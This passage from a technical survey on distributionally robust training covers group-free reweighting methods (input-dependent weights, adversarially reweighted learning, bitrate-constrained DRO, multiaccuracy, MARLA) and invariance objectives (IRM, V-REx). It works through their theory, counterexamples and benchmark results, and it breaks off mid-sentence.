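Several methods fall between CVaR, which can end up focusing on label errors, and group DRO, which needs group labels. They let an adversary choose the example weights, but only from a limited class of functions $\mathcal{W}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(\theta; x,y)\big].$$

Each $w$ is non-negative and averages to one. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains every such function with values up to $1/\alpha$, the objective is CVaR. If it contains only the functions $w_g$ that are constant on one true group and zero elsewhere, the objective is group DRO. A class of intermediate size helps if it contains the true groups but not the arbitrary sets of hard examples that CVaR wrongly upweights.

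The class need not contain a group's $w_g$ exactly. If losses lie between 0 and $M$, then for every $w$ in the class

$$\text{group loss} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] + \tfrac{M}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_P|w_g - w|,$$

so the protection weakens as the closest available $w$ gets further from $w_g$. Suppose that, in the clean version of the numerical example, every function in the class gives the minority exactly its usual tenth of the weight. The objective then equals the mean loss, and training selects the same model as ERM.

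### Weights that depend only on the input

Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, let the weights depend on the input $x$ but not on the label $y$. They assume that groups differ in the inputs they contain, while a given input has the same distribution of labels in every group. The worst case over groups with a share of at least $\alpha$ is then the CVaR of the expected loss at each input:

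$$\min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] - \eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

Random label errors have little effect on this objective, because the adversary cannot give a mislabelled example more weight without also giving more to correctly labelled examples with the same input. In the noisy version of the numerical example, suppose that the mislabelled cases have the same inputs as the rest of the majority. The expected loss at a majority input is then 0.26, and the result depends on whether the inputs reveal who is in the minority:

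| Weights may depend on | Worst case at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Weight on minority |
|---|---|---|
| Each example's loss (CVaR) | 2.0 | 50% |
| The input, which identifies the minority | 1.0 | 100% |
| The input, which does not identify the minority | 0.335 | 10% |

The same thing happens when outcomes are noisy but correctly recorded. In one of Duchi and colleagues' examples, 85 per cent of points have $x$ between 0 and 1 and $y = x$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The other 15 per cent have $x$ between −1 and 0 and $y = -x$ exactly. The line $y = x$ has an average absolute error of 0.80 on the majority and 1.0 on the minority. Ordinary CVaR at level 0.15 is 1.89 for this line, and three quarters of its weight falls on majority points with large noise. The CVaR of the expected loss given $x$ is 1.16, and 60 per cent of its weight falls on the minority.

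In a finite dataset where every input is unique, a function of the input can single out any example, including a mislabelled one, even without seeing the label. One solution is to collect several labels for each input and average their losses. When that is impossible, Duchi and colleagues limit how quickly the weights can change between inputs, so that examples with similar inputs get similar weights. In the dual form, this amounts to moving part of an example's loss to its neighbours, with a penalty that grows with distance, before applying the threshold $\eta$. This shrinks an isolated high loss but not a cluster of them. For convex losses the problem is convex, and gradient descent jointly updates the model, $\eta$ and the amounts moved. Setting the smoothness limit to zero gives ERM, and removing it gives back a worst case over individual examples.

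The smooth objective bounds the loss of any group that has a share of at least $\alpha$ and whose density relative to the population changes no faster than the limit allows. Estimating the worst case over inputs is difficult when there are many features. In the most favourable case of the main theorem, the error falls as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for $d$ features, so halving the error with ten features takes 2,048 times as much data. The method did better than this in simulations, where with 50 features it outperformed both ERM and DRO over individual examples once there were more than 1,000 examples.

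On the COMPAS data, Duchi and colleagues split the test set by each of seven attributes and measured the error rate in the worse group of each split. CVaR raised this error by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points compared with ERM. The smooth version lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6 points for six attributes and made no clear difference for the seventh, being young. The model's inputs included these attributes, so the adversary could represent these groups.

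Groups defined partly by the label are harder to protect this way. Suppose the weights can depend on the background in Waterbirds but not on the bird. The adversary can then emphasise land images as a whole, but only 56 of those 3,554 images show waterbirds. Under the background-reliant model described earlier, those 56 have a loss of 3.0 each, while the average loss on land is 0.10. The restriction therefore stops the adversary from singling out the minority, just as it stops it from singling out label errors.

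Groups can also differ in variables missing from the inputs. Two people with the same recorded offence may have different chances of reoffending because their incomes differ, and income may vary between groups. If knowing the missing variable would change the expected loss at any input by at most $\delta$, a group's loss can exceed the worst case over inputs by at most $\delta$. Duchi and colleagues build such a limit into their training objective, which returns to the worst case over individual examples as $\delta$ grows.

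### Weights computed by a small model

Adversarially reweighted learning, which Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, gives the adversary both the input and the label but limits how complex its weights can be. The adversary is a model $f$ with outputs between 0 and 1. Its weight for example $i$ is

$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}.$$

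Training alternates between updating the main model's parameters to lower the weighted loss and updating the adversary's parameters to raise it. The method assumes that real groups are "computationally identifiable", meaning that some function in the adversary's class can pick them out from inputs and labels. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in the experiments.

Substituting the weights into the average loss gives the worst case that the method minimises:

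$$\frac1n\sum_i \lambda_i \ell_i \;=\; \frac1n\sum_i \ell_i \;+\; \frac{\sum_i f(x_i,y_i)\,\ell_i}{\sum_j f(x_j,y_j)}.$$

The objective is the ordinary mean loss plus the mean loss under the adversary's reweighting. If the adversary can spread all its weight evenly over one group's examples, and it finds the weighting that maximizes the loss, the objective is at least the ordinary mean loss plus that group's mean loss. Half the total weight is always spread evenly over all the training examples, so a minority group with a tenth of the examples can receive at most 55 per cent of the total.

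Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex from the inputs and chose settings by overall performance, without group labels. On UCI Adult, their method raised the lowest area under the ROC curve (AUC) of any group from 0.867 under ERM to 0.881, and the smallest group's AUC from 0.875 to 0.942. Hashimoto and colleagues' χ² method reached 0.843 for the worst group, or 0.869 when tuned for overall performance. Lahoti and colleagues' method also raised the worst group's AUC from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school admissions data, but lowered it from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS.

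Lahoti and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to identify. A linear model predicted race from the other inputs and the label with 61 per cent accuracy on COMPAS, against 90 per cent on Adult and 94 per cent on the law school data. These figures are hard to interpret without the racial make-up of each dataset, because always guessing the largest group may be nearly as accurate.

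Part of the gain on Adult may have come from balancing the classes. Only 23 per cent of the people in that dataset have high incomes, and the adversary gave all of them high weights, even those the model classified correctly. With fixed weights based on known groups instead, the smallest group scored 0.883 when the weights depended on group alone and 0.932 when they depended on both group and label.

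The adversary takes the labels as input, so only its limited complexity keeps it from picking out label errors. In a test on the Adult dataset with randomly flipped labels, adversarial reweighting and χ²-DRO with an assumed share of 0.2 performed about equally well for women until 20 per cent of labels were wrong. Above that level, χ²-DRO deteriorated sharply. Adversarial reweighting also got worse as the noise increased, but less so.

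### Weights with a short description

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) limits the information needed to specify the weights. It starts with a prior distribution $\pi$ over weighting functions, chosen before seeing the data. The adversary then picks another distribution $\delta$ over these functions, subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\delta\|\pi) \le \gamma$, and uses their average under $\delta$. A small $\gamma$ keeps the adversary close to weightings that were likely under the prior.

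The method measures a group's complexity by its description length. Specifying an arbitrary set of 50 mislabelled examples among 1,000 takes about 280 bits, because there are about $2^{280}$ such sets. Specifying one value of one of eight binary attributes takes four bits. The method assumes that real groups, such as birds on an unusual background, have short descriptions given the label, and that random errors do not. If the adversary is linear and the prior is a suitable normal distribution, the KL divergence is the squared length of the adversary's parameter vector, so limiting the information limits the size of the parameters.

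In practice, the adversary receives the label and the features from the last layer of the main network, and returns a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. It maximises the average of $(\ell-\eta)\,w$ minus a complexity penalty, so it gives more weight to examples with losses above $\eta$ that a simple rule can separate from the rest. The main network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, and the two alternate. For the CVaR version with bounded losses, the error in estimating the worst case is of order $\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{(\gamma + C)/n}$, where $C$ depends on the complexity of the main model. This guarantee covers only groups that the limited class can express.

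The experiments with the linear adversary gave these results:

| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.0 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| CVaR | 75.5 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| Bitrate-constrained DRO | 86.4 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.6 | 81.3 | 69.4 |
| Group DRO | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.0 |

The restriction closed most of the gap between CVaR and group DRO, and loosening it moved the results back towards CVaR's. However, these results used settings chosen with group labels on validation data. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, the linear version reached 68.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 55.8 per cent on CelebA.

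A separate test on CivilComments added every combination of two identities with each label, raising the number of groups from 16 to 72. Bitrate-constrained DRO reached 62.5 per cent accuracy in the worst group with a linear adversary and 62.9 with a small network as the adversary. Group DRO, which had trained on the original 16 groups, reached 63.0, so its advantage almost disappeared when the test included groups it had not trained on.

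With random label errors in Waterbirds and CelebA, bitrate-constrained DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than Just Train Twice or CVaR. The description-length argument does not fully explain this result. If 10 per cent of the Waterbirds labels are wrong at random, about 350 landbirds on land are labelled "waterbird", and about 50 real waterbirds on land keep that label. The rule "labelled waterbird, on land" is short, but 87 per cent of the examples it picks out are errors. The adversary can do better only if the network's features also describe the bird well enough to separate the mislabelled landbirds from the real waterbirds.

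### Auditing a finished model

A developer can also search a limited class of subsets after training and correct the mistakes the search finds. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, do this for a classifier $f$ that they can query but not inspect, using a small labelled sample. The classifier returns a probability between 0 and 1, and the true label $y(x)$ is 0 or 1. It is multiaccurate for a class of functions $\mathcal{C}$, with tolerance $\epsilon$, if

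$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y(x))\big] \le \epsilon \quad\text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}.$$

If $\mathcal{C}$ contains both the indicator of a group with share $\alpha$ and the negative of that indicator, the group's average prediction is within $\epsilon/\alpha$ of its average label. This condition limits bias but not error, since a classifier that misclassifies everyone in a group is still unbiased there if half the group has each label.

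To limit the error rate, the class must also contain a function close to the labels within the group. Let $s(x)$ be 1 for group members with label 0, −1 for those with label 1, and 0 outside the group. Then $s(x)(f(x)-y(x))$ is the size of the prediction error for each group member. If some $c$ in the class differs from $s$ by at most $\tau$ on average, multiaccuracy limits the average of this product to $\epsilon + \tau$. Every misclassified member contributes at least one half, so

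$$\text{group error rate} \;\le\; \frac{2(\epsilon+\tau)}{\alpha}.$$

For a group with a tenth of the population and $\epsilon = \tau = 0.005$, the error rate is at most 20 per cent.

The correction procedure, Multiaccuracy Boost, repeatedly fits a simple model $h$, such as a decision tree, to the classifier's errors $f - y$. If $h$ correlates with the errors by more than $\epsilon$, the procedure multiplies the predictions by $e^{-\eta_0 h(x)}$, where $\eta_0$ is a step size, and rescales them. It stops when it finds no correlation above $\epsilon$. It also searches separately among the inputs that the original classifier labelled positive and those it labelled negative, which helps preserve accuracy where the classifier was already right.

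The functions in $\mathcal{C}$ depend only on the input, so they cannot use the label to select errors. Because a flexible auditor can still memorise label noise, the theory assumes a fresh sample in every round. A pattern caused by random errors should not recur in new data.

Kim and colleagues tested the procedure on gender detection, income prediction and a partly simulated medical diagnosis task. It improved accuracy for the minority groups in all three without being given group labels. The gender detection task followed an earlier audit of commercial systems that found accuracy gaps of up to 34 percentage points between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Auditing worked better with image features from a separate network, trained without labels, than with the classifier's own features. This result points to a potential weakness of bitrate-constrained DRO, whose adversary uses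 only the main network's features and cannot find a group that those features do not distinguish.

### Restricting the correction

Another option is to let the weights emphasise any difficult example but limit how the model can change in response. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MARLA. It trains a network by ERM on 80 per cent of the training data and runs it on the rest. Each example $i$ in the rest gets a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label and $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the weighting. MARLA then finds the $k$ directions in which the network's features vary most under these weights. Finally, it minimises the weighted loss by adding a correction to the classifier's raw scores. This correction depends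 only on those $k$ directions, and the rest of the network is left unchanged.

The weights match those of a tilted loss with $1-p_i$ as the loss, but they stay fixed while the correction is trained. MARLA therefore minimises the loss under one reweighting rather than the worst case over many. It assumes that a group's errors lie along a few directions in the features. In a synthetic test with several minorities, each needing a different direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only when $k$ reached the number of minorities. Choosing directions without the weights gave no improvement for any $k$.

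Because $1-p_i$ cannot exceed 1, a single very high loss has less influence than in ordinary tilting. Gourabathina and colleagues present this as protection against a few extreme examples, but it works only for moderate $\gamma$. For CivilComments they set $\gamma$ between 500 and 5,000, and at 500 a difference of 0.01 in probability changes an example's weight by a factor of about 150. They acknowledge that noisy labels can mislead the method and that it cannot recover information the original features lack.

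MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. The tests used no group labels in training or tuning, and settings were chosen by accuracy on the worst class. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 69.1 per cent for ERM, 82.0 when the correction could use every direction and 90.1 with the restriction. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the figures were 41.7, 56.4 and 75.3 per cent. Average accuracy rose from 84.1 to 93.7 per cent on Waterbirds but fell from 88.6 to 79.6 on CheXpert.

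### What improving one group costs the others

Gourabathina and colleagues also prove a lemma about any division of the population into groups. Let $h$ be the candidate model with the lowest average loss over the whole population. Any model whose loss differs from that of $h$ on some group has a higher loss than $h$ on at least one group. Otherwise it would do at least as well as $h$ on every group and better on at least one, so its average loss would be below the minimum.

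This does not mean that the worst group must suffer. The group that loses may be the one that was best served. If a model lowers the loss of a group with share $\alpha$ by $d$, the lemma's argument requires only that the average loss of everyone else rise by at least

$$\frac{\alpha d}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the numerical example, moving from the model that ERM selects to the original model lowers the minority's loss from 1.8 to 1.0. The majority's loss must rise by at least 0.089, and it rises by 0.09. For a minority of one per cent, the same improvement could raise the majority's loss by as little as 0.008.

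The lemma also does not apply to a model that is not the population optimum. Networks trained by ERM minimise a training loss, which differs from both the population loss and the error rate. On Waterbirds, MARLA improved both average and worst-group accuracy, so the ERM network there was far from the most accurate model available.

The lemma matters more when a developer protects some groups and overlooks others. Gourabathina and colleagues use it to show that every division into two or more groups contains at least one group such that, if group DRO omits it, either ERM's model is already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution is worse than ERM for the omitted group. They do not claim that every omission does harm.

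In their simulation, an unlabelled group had spurious correlations opposite to those of the labelled groups, and group DRO gave the unlabelled examples no weight. With one labelled group of 1,000 examples and an unlabelled group of 300, accuracy on the unlabelled group was 85.1 per cent under ERM, 44.8 under group DRO and 86.9 under MARLA. MARLA did better than ERM in ten of the twelve settings they list. In the other two, the unlabelled group was a tenth the size of each labelled group.

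## Invariance across environments and the worst case it implies

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) do not need group labels, but in their original form they need a label on every training example for its environment, such as the hospital or photographer that supplied it. Developers often have such records already, and the environments need not match the groups. Both methods are also more ambitious than group DRO, because they are meant to cover a worst case that includes conditions more extreme than any in the training data.

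### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with a small regression problem. An input $x_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The target $y$ is $x_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$. A second input $x_2$ is an effect of the target, equal to $y$ plus noise of variance 1. In one environment $\sigma^2$ is 10 and in the other it is 20. The best linear prediction from both inputs is

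$$\hat y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,x_2,$$

so the weight on $x_2$ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. The best prediction from $x_1$ alone is simply $x_1$ in both. ERM relies mainly on $x_2$, and its error can grow without limit if the link between $y$ and $x_2$ later breaks. Group DRO with the environments as its groups has the same weakness. Its solution minimises some weighted average of the two environments' losses, and every such average favours $x_2$.

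IRM instead looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which one classifier $w$ is optimal in every environment. Writing $R_e$ for the risk, or average loss, in environment $e$, the problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

For the squared and cross-entropy losses, the constraint means that examples with the same value of $\Phi$ have the same average label in every environment. In the regression problem, $x_1$ satisfies this condition and $x_2$ does not.

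The problem has two levels, because each constraint contains a minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues turn the constraints into a penalty that a neural network can minimise. They restrict $w$ to linear functions and measure how far it is from the best linear function in each environment. The distance between the two sets of weights is a poor measure because it can jump. If the representation is $(x_1, c\,x_2)$ and $c$ is tiny, the best weight on the second feature is enormous, yet the distance drops to zero at exactly $c=0$. The gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is a better measure, because it changes smoothly and is zero at the same solutions.

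One loophole remains. Shrinking $\Phi$ and enlarging $w$ by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged but drives the gradient penalty towards zero. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing $w$ at the number 1, so that $\Phi$ becomes the whole predictor. The practical objective, IRMv1, is

$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\Big|\tfrac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\Big|^2 \Big].$$

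With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi(x)(\Phi(x)-y)]$. The penalty is therefore zero when multiplying all the predictions by a common factor cannot reduce the loss in any environment. This condition is much weaker than the original constraint.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on a modified version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a random 25 per cent of the labels, so even perfect digit recognition would give only 75 per cent accuracy. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the final label in 80 per cent of images in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but in only 10 per cent of test images.

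Colour is the better predictor in training, and ERM relied on it. Its accuracy was 87.4 per cent in training and 17.1 per cent in the test. IRM scored 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test. A network trained by ERM on grey images, where it could not use colour, scored 73.0 per cent in the test.

However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues helped IRM by choosing its settings partly for their accuracy in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues instead trained networks with many random settings, using the squared loss. IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM on test loss overall, but the network with the lowest training objective did notably worse than always predicting zero.

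### The worst case behind risk extrapolation

Group DRO over environments covers only mixtures of the training environments. In Colored MNIST, these are distributions in which colour matches the label between 80 and 90 per cent of the time. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, enlarge the set by allowing negative weights. Their minimax version, MM-REx, minimises

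$$\max_{\sum_e q_e = 1,\; q_e \ge q_{\min}} \sum_e q_e R_e \;=\; (1-m\,q_{\min})\max_e R_e + q_{\min}\sum_e R_e$$

for $m$ environments. The maximum gives the lowest permitted weight to every environment except the worst, which receives the rest. With risks of 0.1 and 0.3 and a minimum weight of −1, it is $2\times0.3 - 0.1 = 0.5$, higher than either observed risk. A minimum weight of zero gives group DRO again.

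Negative weights extend the trend across the training environments beyond their range. Eight times the first Colored MNIST environment minus seven times the second gives a distribution in which colour matches the label $8\times80 - 7\times90 = 10$ per cent of the time. The environments differ in nothing else, so this combination is exactly the test environment, and MM-REx covers it when the minimum weight is −7 or lower. The opposite combination would need a match rate of 160 per cent, which is impossible. The worst case can therefore be a distribution that no real data could have, which makes the bound looser than necessary.

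Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, connect this worst case to a variance penalty. Let $\bar R$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the environments' risks, and let

$$D(q) = \frac1m\sum_e (m\,q_e - 1)^2$$

measure how far the weights are from equal. Then the highest value of $\sum_e q_e R_e$ with $D(q)\le r$ is $\bar R + \sqrt r\,s$. This is the earlier formula for the χ² ball, with environments in place of examples, and it is always exact here because the set allows negative weights. For risks of 0.1 and 0.3, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.1, and a radius of 9 gives weights of −1 and 2 and a worst case of 0.5, as MM-REx does.

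With two environments, the two objectives always agree for a suitable radius. Xie and colleagues describe them as equivalent in general, but with three or more environments the matching radius depends on the model. Suppose one model has risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and another has 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. Their standard deviations are equal, so the variance-penalized objective is lower for the first model, which has the lower mean risk. MM-REx with a minimum weight of −1 is 1.0 for the first model and 0.7 for the second, so minimizing it selects the second, even though its risk is higher in one environment and equal in the other two.

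V-REx, the version that Krueger and colleagues recommend in practice, penalises the variance instead of the standard deviation. Up to a rescaling of $\beta$, its objective is

$$\bar R + \beta s^2 \;=\; \max_{\sum_e q_e = 1}\Big\{\sum_e q_e R_e - \frac{D(q)}{4\beta}\Big\}.$$

Choosing the best radius in the previous formula, $r = 4\beta^2s^2$, gives the right-hand side. V-REx is therefore a worst case in which the adversary is penalized for distance, as in exponential tilting, but may also use negative weights. For the risks 0.1 and 0.3, the lower-risk environment has a negative weight once $\beta$ exceeds 5, so raising that environment's loss lowers the objective. Krueger and colleagues accept this deliberately, because in Colored MNIST a model can stop using colour only by doing worse in the environment where colour is most predictive.

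The right size for the penalty depends on its purpose. Xie and colleagues suggest multiplying the standard deviation by $1.96/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of environments. This gives a statistical margin for the average risk over environments drawn at random. With two environments, the multiplier is 1.39. Covering the Colored MNIST test environment requires weights of 8 and −7 on the two training risks, which correspond to a multiplier of 15. The suggested multiplier shrinks as environments are added, but the multiplier needed to reach a given extreme does not shrink in the same way.

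With the settings Arjovsky and colleagues used for IRM, V-REx scored 68.7 per cent on the Colored MNIST test and MM-REx 66.1, against 22.3 for group DRO. The test environment had again influenced these settings. On a benchmark suite that chooses settings from the training environments alone, ERM, IRM and V-REx all scored about 52 per cent on Colored MNIST. The timing of the penalty also matters, because both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties vanish once a network interpolates the training data. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by raising the penalty's weight after about 100 passes through the data, before the network began to memorise.

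### Variance between environments and between examples

The earlier variance penalties act on differences in loss between individual examples, whereas V-REx acts only on differences in average loss between environments. Suppose the data in the noisy version of the numerical example come from two equally large environments. The minority makes up 5 per cent of one and 15 per cent of the other, and 5 per cent of the examples in each are mislabelled. The risks are then 0.29 and 0.38. The variance between environments is only 0.002, compared with 0.446 between examples, but label errors do not contribute to it because they add the same 0.15 to both risks.

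The difference between the risks is $0.10\times(1.0-0.1) = 0.09$: the difference in the minority's share times the gap between the minority's loss and that of correctly labelled majority examples. Making the risks equal would therefore close the gap between the groups. MM-REx with a minimum weight of −8.5 gives

$$9.5\times0.38 - 8.5\times0.29 = 1.145,$$

which is close to the minority's loss of 1.0. CVaR, which knows nothing about environments, gave 2.0.

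This depends on how the environments differ. If both have a minority share of 10 per cent and the same share of label errors, their risks are equal and V-REx behaves like ERM, however high the minority's loss is. If the minority shares are equal but 3 per cent of the examples in one environment and 7 per cent in the other are mislabelled, the risks are 0.277 and 0.393, and the whole penalty comes from label errors.

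### When an invariant predictor is the safest one

Invariance gives worst-case protection if deployment changes only the spurious relations. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, make this precise for the squared loss. They assume a representation $\Phi^*$ such that the label's mean and variance given $\Phi^*$ are the same in every possible environment. They also assume that in at least one of these environments, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. In Colored MNIST, $\Phi^*$ is the digit's shape, and the second assumption is met by an environment with random colours.

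The proof starts from the fact that predicting the mean label given $\Phi^*$ has the same risk in every environment, namely the label's remaining variance. In the special environment, no predictor has lower risk, so every other predictor's worst-case risk is at least that high.

Arjovsky and colleagues describe the protected set of environments in causal terms. A new environment may change how the inputs arise in any way, provided that the label keeps the same expected value given its causes and its noise stays within a finite range. Spurious relations can weaken, vanish or reverse. The set excludes changes in the core relation, such as a hospital adopting a new definition of a disease.

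The invariance constraint helps little when only the mix of inputs changes and each input keeps its label (covariate shift), because using the entire input already satisfies it. V-REx still has an effect because it penalizes any difference in risk between environments. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their proportions of classes, digits or shades, and V-REx outperformed IRM on all three. In one test with strong imbalances, they tried 340 random settings for each version. IRM never did better than guessing, while V-REx did so in 4.4, 23.7 and 2.0 per cent of trials.

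### When one environment is noisier

An invariant predictor does not have equal risks across environments if the core relation is noisier in one environment than in another. Let $x_1$ have variance 1, let $y$ be $x_1$ plus noise, and let $x_2$ be $y$ plus noise of variance 1. The noise in $y$ has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second.

| Prediction | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Risk if the noise in $x_2$ later has variance 100 |
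|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 or 4 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The predictor $x_1$ is invariant, but its risks are unequal across environments because the extra noise is unpredictable. Among linear predictors, the risks are equal only if the weight on $x_2$ is exactly 1, since any other weight leaves some of the noise in $y$ in the error. A strong V-REx penalty therefore selects $x_2$, the effect of the target. ERM on the pooled data gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.71, so V-REx depends on the unstable input more than ERM does. The IRMv1 penalty is zero here only for the predictor $x_1$ and the predictor that always outputs zero.

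Krueger and colleagues derived this failure and observed it in simulations. In one set of tasks where the target's noise varied, the mean squared error in the weights on the non-causal inputs was 19.2 for their method and 0.10 for IRM. Their proof that equal risks identify the target's causes assumes that the noise is the same in every environment.

Unequal risks can also be a sign that a predictor will do worse in new environments. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments in which two inputs each give an invariant predictor. The first has a risk of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a risk of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If all the training environments have negative values of $\theta$, IRM picks the second predictor, although its risk approaches 0.50 in other environments, which is no better than always predicting zero. A penalty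 on unequal risks would favour the first. Whether a difference in risk is dangerous or just harmless noise depends on facts about the environments that cannot be inferred from the risks alone.

### Too few environments

In practice a developer has few environments and many features that might be spurious. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which the label shifts the averages of some core features by the same amount in every environment, and the averages of $d_e$ spurious features by amounts that vary between environments. All features have normal noise, and the classifier sees a linear mixture of them. With more than $d_e$ training environments, barring coincidences, every linear solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the spurious features. With $d_e$ or fewer environments, if their spurious-feature averages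 are linearly independent, some solution that satisfies the constraint uses the spurious features and has lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better under IRM's objective.

Two spurious features and two environments are enough to see why. Suppose that the background has an average of 2 for one class and −2 for the other in the first environment, and is useless in the second, while the lighting does the reverse. Neither is a stable guide, but their sum is equally informative in both environments. Let the core feature have averages of 1 and −1, and give every feature noise of variance 1 and the classes equal shares:

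| Classifier uses | Error, both training environments | Error if background and lighting both reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Background plus lighting | 7.9% | 99.8% |
| All three | 4.2% | 95.8% |

All three rows satisfy IRM's constraint. IRM selects the last row, which is also the linear classifier that ERM selects. A third environment in which background and lighting both had averages of 2 and −2 would rule out that classifier.

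More environments may not suffice for a flexible network. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a predictor that uses only the core features in a region around the training environments' averages and behaves like ERM outside it. With many dimensions, almost every training example lies inside the region. Under one of their bounds, with 1,000 spurious dimensions and a moderately large region, the fraction outside is below $10^{-13}$. The IRMv1 penalty is then negligible, and no realistic dataset would be large enough to distinguish this predictor from one that uses only the core features everywhere. In a new environment far enough from the training environments, nearly every input falls outside the region, and if the spurious relations reverse strongly enough there, the error rate can exceed 97 per cent.

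The same arguments apply to V-REx and similar objectives, so minimising them does not guarantee invariance either. But ordinary training would not necessarily find the contrived predictor these arguments rely on, and on Colored MNIST, with well-chosen settings, it evidently does not.

### The gap between IRM and its penalty

Even with unlimited data and environments, IRMv1 can select a predictor that IRM excludes. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, each coded, like the label, as 1 or −1. In their counterexample, shape disagrees with the label 10 per cent of the time, and colour disagrees 20 per cent of the time in one training environment and 25 per cent in the other. IRM predicts 0.8 times the shape. With a very large penalty, IRMv1 predicts 0.956 times the shape when shape and colour agree, and 0.294 times the shape when they disagree.

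The second predictor passes IRMv1's test, since rescaling it would help in neither environment. In each one, the average of its squared output equals the average of its output times the label (0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second). But it isn't invariant, because among examples to which it assigns 0.294, the average label is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. A nonlinear $w$, which IRM's constraint allows for, could adjust that output separately in each environment, whereas a single multiplier would also change the other outputs.

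When colour disagrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, the loss is 0.18 for IRM, about 0.3 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1's solution. Adding training environments does not help unless the average rate of disagreement lies between about 29 and 71 per cent. All three predictors have the same sign, so they make the same errors, on 10 per cent of examples, and differ only in confidence. IRMv1 also did less badly with real networks than the theory predicts, with about the same test loss as ERM on a Colored MNIST task with these rates.

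Sampling noise causes a separate problem, because no useful predictor is likely to satisfy the constraints exactly in finite data. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which IRM learns to use shape and changed their rates by half a percentage point or less to imitate sampling error. The only predictor that then satisfied the linear constraint exactly was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate penalty tolerates such errors, but nobody has a principled way to choose its strength.

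### What IRM can still achieve

Ahuja and colleagues give the main theoretical defense of IRM. They require only that the penalty be below a tolerance $\epsilon$, and compare how much data IRM and ERM need. Under covariate shift, both approach the same predictor with similar amounts of data, and neither is clearly better. If a hidden common cause or an effect of the label creates the spurious relation, ERM stays biased however much data it receives. For data generated by linear or polynomial equations, IRM comes within a distance of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ of the invariant predictor using on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ examples, so halving that distance takes about 16 times as much data.

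Their experiments followed the same pattern. On three versions of Colored MNIST, which had hidden common causes, effects of the label, or both, IRM did much better than ERM at every sample size. On a fourth version, which had covariate shift, the two performed similarly.

These results resolve the concern about finite samples but not the one about the number of environments. For $n$ inputs and polynomials of degree $p$, the guarantee needs on the order of $n^p$ environments, or about a hundred for ten inputs and degree two. Ahuja and colleagues and Rosenfeld and colleagues thus agree that the number of varied environments limits what IRM can guarantee. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that two environments were often enough in their own experiments, such as Colored MNIST, which has a single spurious feature.

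### Separating shifts from noise

A recent method avoids V-REx's confusion between a shifted environment and a noisy one. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, starts from the fact that the squared-error risk in an environment has two parts,

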